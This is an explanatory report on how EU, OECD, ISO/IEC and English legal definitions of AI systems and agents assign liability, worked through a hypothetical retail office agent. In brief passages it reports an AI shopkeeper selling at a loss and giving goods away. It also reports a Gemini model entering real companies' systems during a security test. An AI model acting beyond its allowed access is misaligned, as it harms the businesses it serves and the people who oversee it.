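# How legal definitions of autonomous AI systems decide who is responsible

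## How does a definition decide who is responsible?

Statutes, technical standards and contracts define autonomous AI systems to establish which software they cover and who bears the related duties or costs. They share no single definition. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates an "AI system", roughly a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Product liability law, under which people claim compensation for harm from defective goods, depends on how it defines "product" and "manufacturer", while traffic law depends on how it defines "driver". Companies that buy and sell AI write further definitions into their contracts and can agree on almost anything.

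The wording of a definition matters because AI systems have no legal personality, so a regulator or a court has to find a person or a company to hold responsible. English law starts from that premise, according to *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the law firm Freshfields' account of a statement published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026. The Taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, and its statements do not bind the courts. Finding who is responsible is harder with AI agents, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes as systems that take actions on their own towards complex goals, with only limited human oversight. Often nobody chose the particular action that caused the harm, and several firms helped to make the agent.

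Much of the law is very new. The EU's revised product liability rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, those whose purpose or product type brings the heaviest rules, start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The lawyer Tom Whittaker pointed out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026) that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts. So most confident statements about who would pay for an agent's mistake are interpretations of legal texts that a judge may read differently.

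### Three things called "responsibility"

A company must meet its duties to a regulator whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under the AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system under its own name must run a continuous risk management process. If it doesn't, it breaks the law even if the system never makes a mistake.

When a company or an individual is liable to an injured person, a court can order them to pay for the person's loss. The AI Act does not create this liability. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reported the Taskforce's observation that the Act contains extensive regulatory measures but does not address liability in private law. The Act's preamble, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves existing rights to compensation "unaffected and fully applicable".

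A contract divides losses only among the businesses that signed it, for instance through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse another company's losses. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), contract terms should remain the main way for companies in the AI business to resolve disputes over these losses under English law.

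A company can have a regulatory duty, liability for harm, or a contractual duty to indemnify without having the others. A seller that skipped its required risk management owes no damages if its system has harmed nobody. A firm that sells a plain rule-following program, such as a boiler controller, falls outside the AI Act. But the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, so the firm owes compensation if a defect in the controller burns down somebody's house. A supplier that signed an indemnity may have to reimburse a customer for a claim that the injured person could not have brought against the supplier directly.

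If a claimant shows that a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the directive requires the court to presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Contracts can shift a loss between businesses after one of them has paid, but they cannot limit or exclude what a company owes the injured person under the directive.

### Negligence and strict liability

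An injured person who has no contract with anyone involved has, broadly, two routes to compensation.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. In Whittaker's summary of the English rule, a person is liable if they owed someone a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. The dispute is about conduct: what the defendant did, what a careful person in the same position would have done, and whether either could have foreseen the harm.

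Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In EU product liability law, the test is whether the product was as safe as the public may fairly expect. A manufacturer must pay when one of its glass bottles explodes in a customer's hand, however careful it was. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The European Parliament and Council eased that burden for complicated technology. Where proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. Without some rule of this kind, a person hurt by a machine-learning system would have to explain its inner workings to a judge.

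The kind of claim available can depend on how the law defines a product. The EU directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it, including over the cloud. England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods", and software on its own probably does not qualify, so strict liability applies to AI there mainly when the AI is part of a physical product such as a robot. A developer could therefore be strictly liable for a faulty program under the EU rules but liable only for carelessness in England. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, is now looking at this.

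### Where the definitions do their work

Before anyone can argue about carelessness or defects, they must identify a defendant, and an AI product usually has several possible ones. The value chain is the series of companies involved, from making a model to using the finished system. In the AI Act's version, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, one company provides a general-purpose AI model (a model that can do many distinct tasks and be part of many different systems), another builds a system on it, and a "deployer" uses that system. The Taskforce used a longer list that also includes data providers and hosting suppliers.

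The model's developer understands the model best, while the companies further down the supply chain understand the setting where it is used. Some risks appear only once someone has connected the model to particular tools and set it to work. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted managing risk onto end users who had little practical control over it.

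Definitions sort this crowd in three ways.

- **They set what a law covers.** The AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain, so the maker of a program that merely executes rules people wrote has no duties under it.
- **They name roles.** The Act's list of definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, leaves personal, non-professional use out of the term "deployer", so a shop whose agent answers its email has a role under the Act and a man who runs the same agent at home for his own letters does not.
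- **They open or close a defence.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability under the European Parliament and Council's directive by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software still "within the manufacturer's control".

According to the directive's preamble, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can send it updates, which for a lot of AI software means as long as anyone uses it.

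### The responsibility gap

All of this assumes that someone in the chain can fairly be held responsible for what the machine did. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no such person when the machine can learn.

Matthias's argument starts from control. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, it is clear who has control. The operating manual lists what the device will do, and an operator who runs it accordingly takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a candle that is working normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

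A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that analyses the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, causing a missed meeting and a large financial loss. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted itself to the building after installation, and that nobody could have predicted its decision. In another of his cases, an advanced robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Matthias thinks better engineering would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not help either, because the statistic does not rule out a single bad decision. Society must then either blame people for things they could not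 control or accept a gap in which nobody is responsible.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, offers one reply to the moral claim, arguing that responsibility does not require control at the moment of the accident. Consider a driver with epilepsy who knows that she might have a seizure, drives anyway, has one, and injures a cyclist. She is answerable even though she could not control the car during the seizure, because she chose to take a risk she understood. On this view, someone who sends out a self-driving car is in the same position, because he knows that it might hit a cyclist even though he cannot know when.

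The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. This concession is larger for an agent with access to a company's email, purchasing and warehouse than for a car, whose possible accidents make a fairly short list. The agent can go wrong in ways that its owner would struggle to write down in advance.

The chapter also distinguishes the gap from the "problem of many hands", in which many people are at fault and it is hard to work out each person's share. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman slept while the doors stood open, nobody checked them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Many disputes over AI agents will probably resemble the ferry case more than the lift case.

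The law can leave the moral question alone, because a court can make someone pay without finding that anyone deserves blame. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, so he gave this possibility too little attention. The European Parliament and Council call liability without fault the "sole means of adequately addressing" the risks of modern technology, and they address his case almost directly: a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Matthias treats the manufacturer's inability to predict the machine as an excuse, while under the directive, having designed such a machine is a reason to hold the manufacturer liable. Matthias also uses "control" to mean being able to foresee what the machine will do, whereas in the directive it means being able to send the machine an update.

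This closes the gap only for some losses. The directive compensates for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the child's injury is the kind of harm it covers. It leaves purely financial losses, such as those from the executive's missed meeting, to other law.

English negligence law can decide who is responsible in some cases. The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Matthias, by contrast, thought that growing autonomy made the developer less responsible. But negligence requires that someone was careless. If a company had good reason to use a system and used it carefully, but someone was still hurt, then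 in the Taskforce's words "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which in practice means on the victim. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the consultation had drawn questions about this situation.

### An office agent that goes wrong three times

In a hypothetical case, a retailer buys an office agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on an AI lab's general-purpose model. The retailer assigns an employee to watch what the agent does.

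Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real-world test in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The retailer's agent has wider powers, and three things go wrong. It unfairly rejects an applicant, who loses the chance of a job. It orders 10,000 units of a product instead of 100, leaving the retailer with 9,900 units it did not want. It also sends a warehouse robot a wrong instruction, which leads the robot to injure a visitor.

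## How do standards bodies define AI systems, agents and autonomy?

The retailer's office agent orders stock, rejects applicants and instructs a robot without asking anyone to approve each step. It is an AI system with a good deal of autonomy under the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. But it is automated and has no autonomy under the definitions of ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards for industry. Neither definition alone makes anyone liable for the 9,900 surplus units, but legislators copy these definitions and companies put them in contracts, so the difference can matter in court.

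### What the OECD changed in 2023

The OECD adopted its first definition of an AI system in May 2019, in a non-binding recommendation on AI. Member countries approved a new version in November 2023 (OECD, 2024). EU legislators were then finishing the AI Act and used most of the revision in it. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces the 2019 wording, and *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) quotes the 2023 wording.

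| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | as OECD 2023 |
| How it works | no wording | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | as OECD 2023 |
| Effects | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 |
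| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2019 |
| Change after release | no wording | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

Some of these changes clarify what the definition covers. With "content" added, it covers a chatbot's essay whether or not the essay counts as a prediction. "Can influence" covers a system that has not yet affected anything. The inference phrase is more important because it separates AI from ordinary software, which nothing in the 2019 text did.

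The Act models its definition on the OECD's but includes autonomy in the definition itself, whereas the OECD mentions it in a separate sentence about how AI systems vary. The European Commission reads autonomy in the Act as some independence from human involvement.

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because AI systems can learn new objectives, according to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*. Suppose the office agent learned from months of sales data that empty shelves cost more than full warehouses, and began to seek the largest bulk discount. Nobody at the retailer or the vendor chose that objective. If a statute had copied the 2019 wording, the vendor could argue that the agent was not pursuing human-defined objectives when it ordered 10,000 units, and so was not then an "AI system". It isn't a strong argument, since somebody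 did tell the agent to keep the shop stocked. The revised wording rules it out, because the agent remains an AI system whatever objective it pursues, and its provider keeps any duties that come with that.

The OECD explains on its website that an AI system's objectives always trace back to a human who began its development, though some systems form implicit sub-objectives of their own. Any machine's objectives can be traced to a human in this way, but that does not help a court decide which human is responsible. When an agent buys goods for a retailer, for example, the AI lab began developing the model, the vendor wrote the agent's standing instructions, and the retailer told it what to buy.

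### Automated but not autonomous

The main international vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), usually cited as 22989. It defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD removed from its own definition sixteen months later. The rest of the definition resembles the OECD's 2019 text, except that it refers to "varying levels of automation" rather than autonomy.

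"Automated" and "autonomous" have separate definitions. A system is automated if it "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it can change its own goal, or the domain it was meant for, without anyone outside stepping in, controlling it or overseeing it. A system that operates under such external constraints is "heteronomous".

A table in the standard turns this into a ladder:

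- **Level 0, no automation:** an operator fully controls the system.
- **Level 1, assistance:** the system helps the operator.
- **Level 2, partial automation:** some sub-functions run by themselves under an outside agent's control.
- **Level 3, conditional automation:** the system performs a specific task continuously while someone stands ready to take over.
- **Level 4, high automation:** the system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention.
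- **Level 5, full automation:** it performs the whole mission that way.
- **Level 6, autonomy:** it can change its own domain of use or goals without outside control.

The lower levels resemble the car industry's levels of driving automation, but the top level has no counterpart there. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, equate what most people call "full autonomy" with level 5. They warn readers not to confuse it with a system's power to change its own goals, which they call "the domain of science fiction".

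The office agent chooses suppliers and quantities by itself. It cannot decide to leave retail and trade shares instead, and an employee monitors its work. It therefore sits between levels 3 and 5 on the ISO/IEC scale, depending on the task and on how ready the employee is to step in. Better performance alone will not raise it to level 6.

This distinction is less firm than it looks. The standard's list of AI terms doesn't define "goal". If a learned sub-objective counts as a modified goal, many current agents meet half of the test for autonomy. The other half depends on whether anyone oversees the system, so on a literal reading a retailer could turn an autonomous system into a heteronomous one by assigning someone to monitor it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) takes the ISO/IEC definition to be mainly about the absence of human oversight, so it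 proposes a different scale based on what the system can do, from a deterministic program to one that modifies or copies itself. Nannini and colleagues emphasize changing goals, which seems closer to the text, though "science fiction" is a confident verdict when the standard doesn't define "goal".

ISO does not keep to the distinction everywhere, either. A standard for earth-moving machinery from ISO (2025) defines "levels of automation and autonomy" together.

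The meaning of "autonomous" can change how much liability a contract excludes. Suppose the vendor's terms exclude liability for "losses caused by autonomous decisions of the system". If the contract adopts the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the exclusion covers practically nothing, because under that vocabulary the agent makes no autonomous decisions. If it uses the OECD's looser sense of the word, the exclusion could cover the entire order of 10,000 units. The retailer should check which meaning the contract uses before signing it.

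The ISO/IEC definition of "AI agent" has the opposite problem because it covers too much. It includes anything automated that senses its surroundings, reacts to them and "takes actions to achieve its goals". A thermostat nearly meets that description. oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, uses the same definition in *Agentic AI* for agents that run on large general-purpose models. Because the definition fits both, a court or regulator cannot use it to decide which of them needs a supervisor.

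### Roles that do not line up

ISO/IEC 22989 also names the parties involved with an AI system: producer, provider, customer, partner, subject and relevant authorities. Broadly, a producer designs and builds the system, a provider supplies it as a product or service, and a customer uses it. Partners include data suppliers and auditors, and the subject is whoever the system affects.

The EU AI Act defines these roles differently. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The vendor that built and sold the office agent is both producer and provider in ISO/IEC terms, but only the provider under the Act. If the vendor had instead paid a contractor to write the agent and sold it under the vendor's brand, the contractor would be the ISO/IEC producer, but the vendor would still have the provider's duties under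 the Act. A shop that resells the agent under the vendor's name might be a provider in ISO/IEC terms, but under the Act it would normally be a distributor, with lighter duties.

"Deployer" is even easier to misread. ISO/IEC treats deployment as a stage before operation, so the vendor's engineer who installs the agent is deploying it. Under the Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, in this case the retailer. A contract that requires "the deploying party" to test the agent could therefore refer to either the vendor or the retailer.

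The ISO/IEC list has no separate role for the employee who watches the agent. The closest match is the "controller" in a later ISO/IEC document, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which describes how a controller takes over a system and hands it back. It covers the points in the interface where someone can intervene, the time and effort intervening takes, and the uncertainty on both sides during a handover. An engineer could use it to design the button that pauses the office agent's orders.

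The ISO/IEC specification would be less helpful to a lawyer. It expressly leaves open who is in charge of controlling the system, and the controller may be an authorised human "or another external agent", which could include other software. EU data protection law also uses the word "controller" differently, to mean whoever decides why and how to use personal data. For the rejected applicant's file, that is probably the retailer, even if nobody there ever pauses the system.

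### Newer attempts to define agents

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that researchers have used "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s. The companies that sell agents have not settled on one meaning either. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes the mechanism, in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A buyer who reads OpenAI's description learns what to expect from the product but very little about when to intervene. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

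The European Data Protection Supervisor, the public body that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several communicating agents. By that definition, the office agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI, because it works alone. Osmond and Jego object that a single model with tools and a goal already creates the risks people worry about. They are right at least about this case, where one agent and one wrong instruction were enough to injure the visitor.

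According to Nannini and colleagues, a February 2026 OECD paper on agentic AI relates agents to the 2023 definition of an AI system and suggests sorting them by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. All four are properties of the system or its setting. They could help a regulator decide which agents deserve attention, but they do not identify the company responsible for an agent.

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, issued in January 2026, instead makes human accountability one of its main parts. Under it, organisations should limit an agent's powers before using it and allocate responsibility among the people involved. This is closer to what an injured person needs to know, but because the guidance is voluntary, it does not make anyone legally liable.

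In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for agents, whose subjects include agents' security and identity. Identity bears directly on responsibility. If a supplier cannot tell which agent placed an order, or on whose authority, the parties have to settle whose agent it was before they can settle who pays. NIST's older risk management framework describes arrangements between people and AI that run "from fully autonomous to fully manual", but it has no separate category for agents.

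### Is autonomy a scale at all?

Osmond and Jego reject that image of a range with manual work at one end and autonomy at the other. They criticize the EU, the OECD and NIST for using it.

Their case depends on how engineers build agents. A language model by itself takes in text, produces text and stops. To make an agent, an engineer writes a program that calls the model repeatedly. Each time, the model proposes an action, and the program carries it out with a tool such as a database or an email account and returns the result to the model. Osmond and Jego regard the step from a single pass to this loop as a change of structure, so for them autonomy is not a "level" or a slider, and it doesn't depend on how advanced the model is. They consider an older, smaller model "highly agentic" if it runs in a loop and can write to a database, but see no agency in a state-of-the-art model that only writes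 text.

They conclude that regulators should examine what gives an agent its powers, such as its standing instructions, permissions and the barriers around it, instead of concentrating on the most advanced models. They also conclude that regulators should distrust numbered levels, because a rule that begins at level 4 creates a safe harbour for a level 3 agent that can already plan and act with tools.

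The first conclusion is sound and would move attention towards the vendor and the retailer, who set most of the permissions. But the claim about scales does not follow from the point about loops. Two retailers could use identical agents, with only one retailer capping each order at £200 and sending anything larger to a manager. The loop would be the same in both shops, but the agent without a cap would have more freedom to do damage. Permissions and barriers come in degrees, as do "highly agentic" and the "minimal human intervention" in Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition.

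*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) suggests that the two approaches can work together. It rates agents by inspecting the code that runs them for the possible impact of their actions and the oversight built into the program. The paper piloted this method on a few applications made with one toolkit, AutoGen. The pilot is evidence that an inspector can identify degrees of autonomy from an agent's architecture, but it doesn't yet show that different inspectors would agree on the rating.

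*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that unless definitions distinguish degrees of autonomy, the same rules would apply to a program that follows a fixed workflow and an agent that acts independently. Those rules would be either needlessly strict for the program or dangerously lax for the agent.

The scales measure different things under one name. The levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* begin with how many kinds of task a system can do on its own. Those in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* depend on technical traits such as adaptability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an organisation authorises an agent to do and how much accountability the organisation accepts, regardless of the agent's ability. Its five levels are called "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on",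 "mind on" and "mind off".

On that last scale, the retailer's agent is at the third level, "eyes on", because it acts while an employee supervises. If the retailer moves the employee to another job and leaves the agent running, the agent rises at least one level. Its code has not changed, so it would stay at the same level on a scale of technical traits.

The permission scale is the most useful of these for deciding responsibility, because each level records a choice by an identifiable organisation. It is also easy to abuse, since a retailer can write "eyes on" in its policy and then give the employee 400 orders a day to check. The parties learn almost nothing from a statute or contract that refers to "level 3 autonomy" without naming the scale, because different scales define their levels differently.

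### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO standards are voluntary. BSI, the British national standards body, also warns in its edition of 22989, *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

Lawyers can still use standards as evidence in a negligence claim, where a published standard is a convenient guide to what a careful firm would have done. If the injured visitor sued the vendor, their lawyer could cite the ISO/IEC specification on controllability and ask why the warehouse robot had no workable way for a person to take over. The vendor could reply that few firms follow the specification, but that reply may fail. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case, an appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not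 supply radios.

The EU AI Act gives certain standards a stronger effect. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write standards that match the Act's requirements. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a high-risk system built to that standard meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The provider may use another method, but then has to show that it works. The presumption applies to duties to regulators, not to claims for compensation.

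A European standard does not automatically have this effect. CEN approved the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary as a European standard on 26 June 2023, according to CEN's *Information technology* (2023), and its members must adopt it nationally without alteration. But the vocabulary only defines terms, and it is not among the main draft standards for the Act that Nannini and colleagues list. This is fortunate because the Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and a judge who used the vocabulary's definition of "autonomy" might conclude that the Act applies to no existing system.

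The standards that will give a presumption of conformity are late. As of April 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, only the quality management draft had been through public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The drafts on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data quality and bias were still working documents. CEN and CENELEC had allowed the six most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a successful vote, and hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

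Opinions differ on how well these standards will deal with agents. Nannini and colleagues expect them to help, noting that the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". None of the drafts uses "agent" as a separate category. Nannini and colleagues attribute this to the design of the Act, whose drafters chose to regulate AI systems by what they do so that new ways of building them would not require new definitions.

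## Is an AI agent an "AI system" under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act has no category for agents, so the vendor's and the retailer's duties for the office agent depend on whether it meets the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). It almost certainly does, but this alone requires very little of either company. The heavier duties depend on the use the vendor intends, so much the same software could come with many obligations or hardly any.

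### What counts as an AI system

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission splits the Article 3(1) definition of an AI system into seven elements: a machine base, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and influence on an environment. The guidelines do not bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means, so a company that relies on the Commission's reading takes some legal risk.

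"Machine-based" excludes almost nothing, since the Commission would accept a quantum computer or even a biological system that computes.

The autonomy requirement is nearly as easy to satisfy. Under the Act's preamble, a system must have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission takes this to exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that produces its own recommendation from data someone types in is autonomous enough, because nobody specified exactly what the recommendation would be. The retailer therefore cannot take the office agent outside the Act by making an employee approve every order. The degree of autonomy matters mainly later, when the provider decides what oversight and safety measures the system needs.

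The Act's definition covers systems that "may exhibit" adaptiveness, which the Commission takes to mean that a system need not learn anything after release. Many agents run on a language model whose internal settings stay fixed after training, but this does not exempt them from the Act.

The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, whether explicit or implicit, from its intended purpose. Its example is a company's virtual assistant, whose objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. The Act's risk categories depend on the intended purpose. If the office agent learned from old hiring records to prefer applicants from certain postcodes, it would therefore stay in the same risk category, even though it had gained an implicit objective that nobody wanted.

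### Inference and the software it excludes

Nearly any useful program has some independence and some objective, so inference is the main feature that separates AI systems from other software. The preamble excludes systems that run only on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Developers can make a system capable of inference by using machine learning, where the system learns from data, or logic- and knowledge-based methods, where it reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The Commission applies the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to building a system as well as using it, so a system that stopped learning after training is still covered.

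The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Inside the definition | Outside the definition |
|---|---|
| A spam filter that learned from emails people had labelled | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month |
| An early medical expert system that reasons from doctors' encoded knowledge | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a preset formula |
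| An energy forecast that finds complex patterns in meter and weather data | A shop's forecast of daily sales from past averages |

Before it bought the agent, the retailer might have used a program similar to the shop forecast, which averaged past sales and reordered stock when it fell below a fixed level. If someone had typed extra zeros into that program and it had ordered 10,000 units, the AI Act would not have applied to the mistake. The office agent meets the definition because its language model learned from data, and it still does even if it uses the old program as one of its tools.

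The boundary is less firm for simple statistical software. The Commission concedes that some of the systems it excludes can infer in a narrow way, and that some technically use machine learning. It excludes them because they do little more than basic data processing, or because a simple statistical rule would perform as well. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system should be excluded. But Article 3(1) mentions neither performance nor age. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI, yet it excludes a chess program that works by searching.

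This could matter to job applicants. The Commission names logistic regression, a decades-old way of estimating probabilities from data, among the traditional methods it discusses when explaining what the definition excludes. A vendor that used it to rank applicants could argue that its product is not an AI system and that it therefore has no duties under the Act. The Court might well disagree, because the product would still have learned from data whom to reject. A vendor whose agent is built on a large language model could not make this argument.

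### Does the definition cover actions?

The European Commission addressed agents in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated answer on its help site for the Act. It says the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and that the rules for both apply to them. But it says an agent will only "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because people use the word "agent" for different things. It also describes its thinking on how to regulate agents as "only preliminary".

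It treats agents as systems because they usually have some form of interface. This is a weak reason, since the office agent might work overnight without anyone looking at a screen. But Article 3(1) does not require an interface, and the preamble mentions a user interface only as one example of what a developer adds to a model to make a system. The program that calls the model repeatedly and the tools it uses are also such additions.

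A more serious objection came from Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. In September 2025 he asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents and whether it planned a separate strategy for them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered with what she called "preliminary observations", which Lagodinsky then asked her to clarify. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the warning and the exchange for the news service MLex in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

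The wording of Article 3(1) gives this objection some support. It lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, all of which a person could read and then ignore, whereas an agent can place an order or delete a file itself.

But the objection looks weaker given how an agent acts. To order stock, the office agent's language model writes an instruction that names the purchasing tool, the product and the number 10,000. The program around the model passes this instruction to the purchasing system, which places the order. The instruction is an output, and the order is its effect on a "virtual environment", which in the Commission's guidelines includes data flows and software ecosystems. The guidelines also describe a system that outputs a decision as producing an outcome in its surroundings without human intervention. The definition introduces its list of outputs with "such as", so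 a court could add to the list if necessary.

Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They say the phrase about influencing environments describes exactly what separates an agent from a model that only writes text. A vendor seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that the AI only wrote the instruction and ordinary software carried it out, because the vendor sells both as one product and the Commission counts all of a system's software components as part of the machine.

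Lagodinsky's concern applies more strongly to the duties that follow from the definition. A high-risk system must be accurate, and its provider must state how accurate it is. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that measuring accuracy requires a clear standard for a correct output. Such a standard exists for image recognition, where a tester can compare the system's answers with labelled pictures. But an agent may take dozens of steps to complete a purchase, and several routes may be acceptable. Even if one of the agent's mistakes was the order for 10,000 units, the provider could truthfully report that 99% of its steps were correct.

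According to Bertuzzi (2026), Virkkunen returned to the subject in April 2026, saying that the Act covers agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems and that the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks. A general-purpose AI system is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. That description fits an agent that will do any office task, but is a poorer fit for one that only orders stock.

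### One agent, two sets of duties

According to guidance quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the Act distinguishes a model from the system built on it, although people often treat the two terms as synonyms. The guidance gives the example of a voice translator that its user sees as a single system but that uses three models: one turns speech into text, another translates the text, and a third turns the translation back into speech.

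Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, as the retailer's is, the law regulates the model and the agent separately. The lab has duties for the model, and the vendor has duties for the agent. If the agent is high-risk, the vendor's duties are heavy, and the retailer has lighter ones as the deployer. If the lab sold its own office agent, it would have the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

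There is a practical case for this split. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a lab can stop its model from repeating sensitive training data more reliably than vendors could by each adding their own filter. But the vendor decides whether the agent can place an order without anyone's approval, and the lab may never learn that the agent has this permission.

A lab has more duties if its model poses "systemic risk", broadly meaning that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm on a large scale. A model can be classified this way because its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, or because the Commission designates it. The Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can decide whether it is designated. The degree of autonomy can therefore help decide how strictly the Act regulates the model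 inside an AI system, even though it hardly matters to whether something is an AI system.

Labs can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code requires a lab to assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The lab must also test what the model can do with tools and over long sequences of actions. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code gives a lab a presumption of conformity. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards create that presumption, and the Commission had not yet requested any for models. The Parliament's account matches the Act more closely, so a lab that follows the code may still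 have to defend its compliance.

None of these duties would help the retailer much. A lab could assess all four risks thoroughly and the retailer could still end up with 9,900 unwanted units, because surplus stock is not a systemic risk.

Even when a model meets the definition, how the law applies can depend on whether the model has been released. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Since August, the AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that it is unclear how these powers apply to a model not yet on the market. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market or puts it into service.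 The Commission told her that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Both can be right, since a provider may have duties before release that the AI Office cannot yet enforce by ordering a recall.

### How a system becomes high-risk

According to the Commission, the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways.

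- **The product route:** the system is a product under certain EU safety laws, or the provider means it to be a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.
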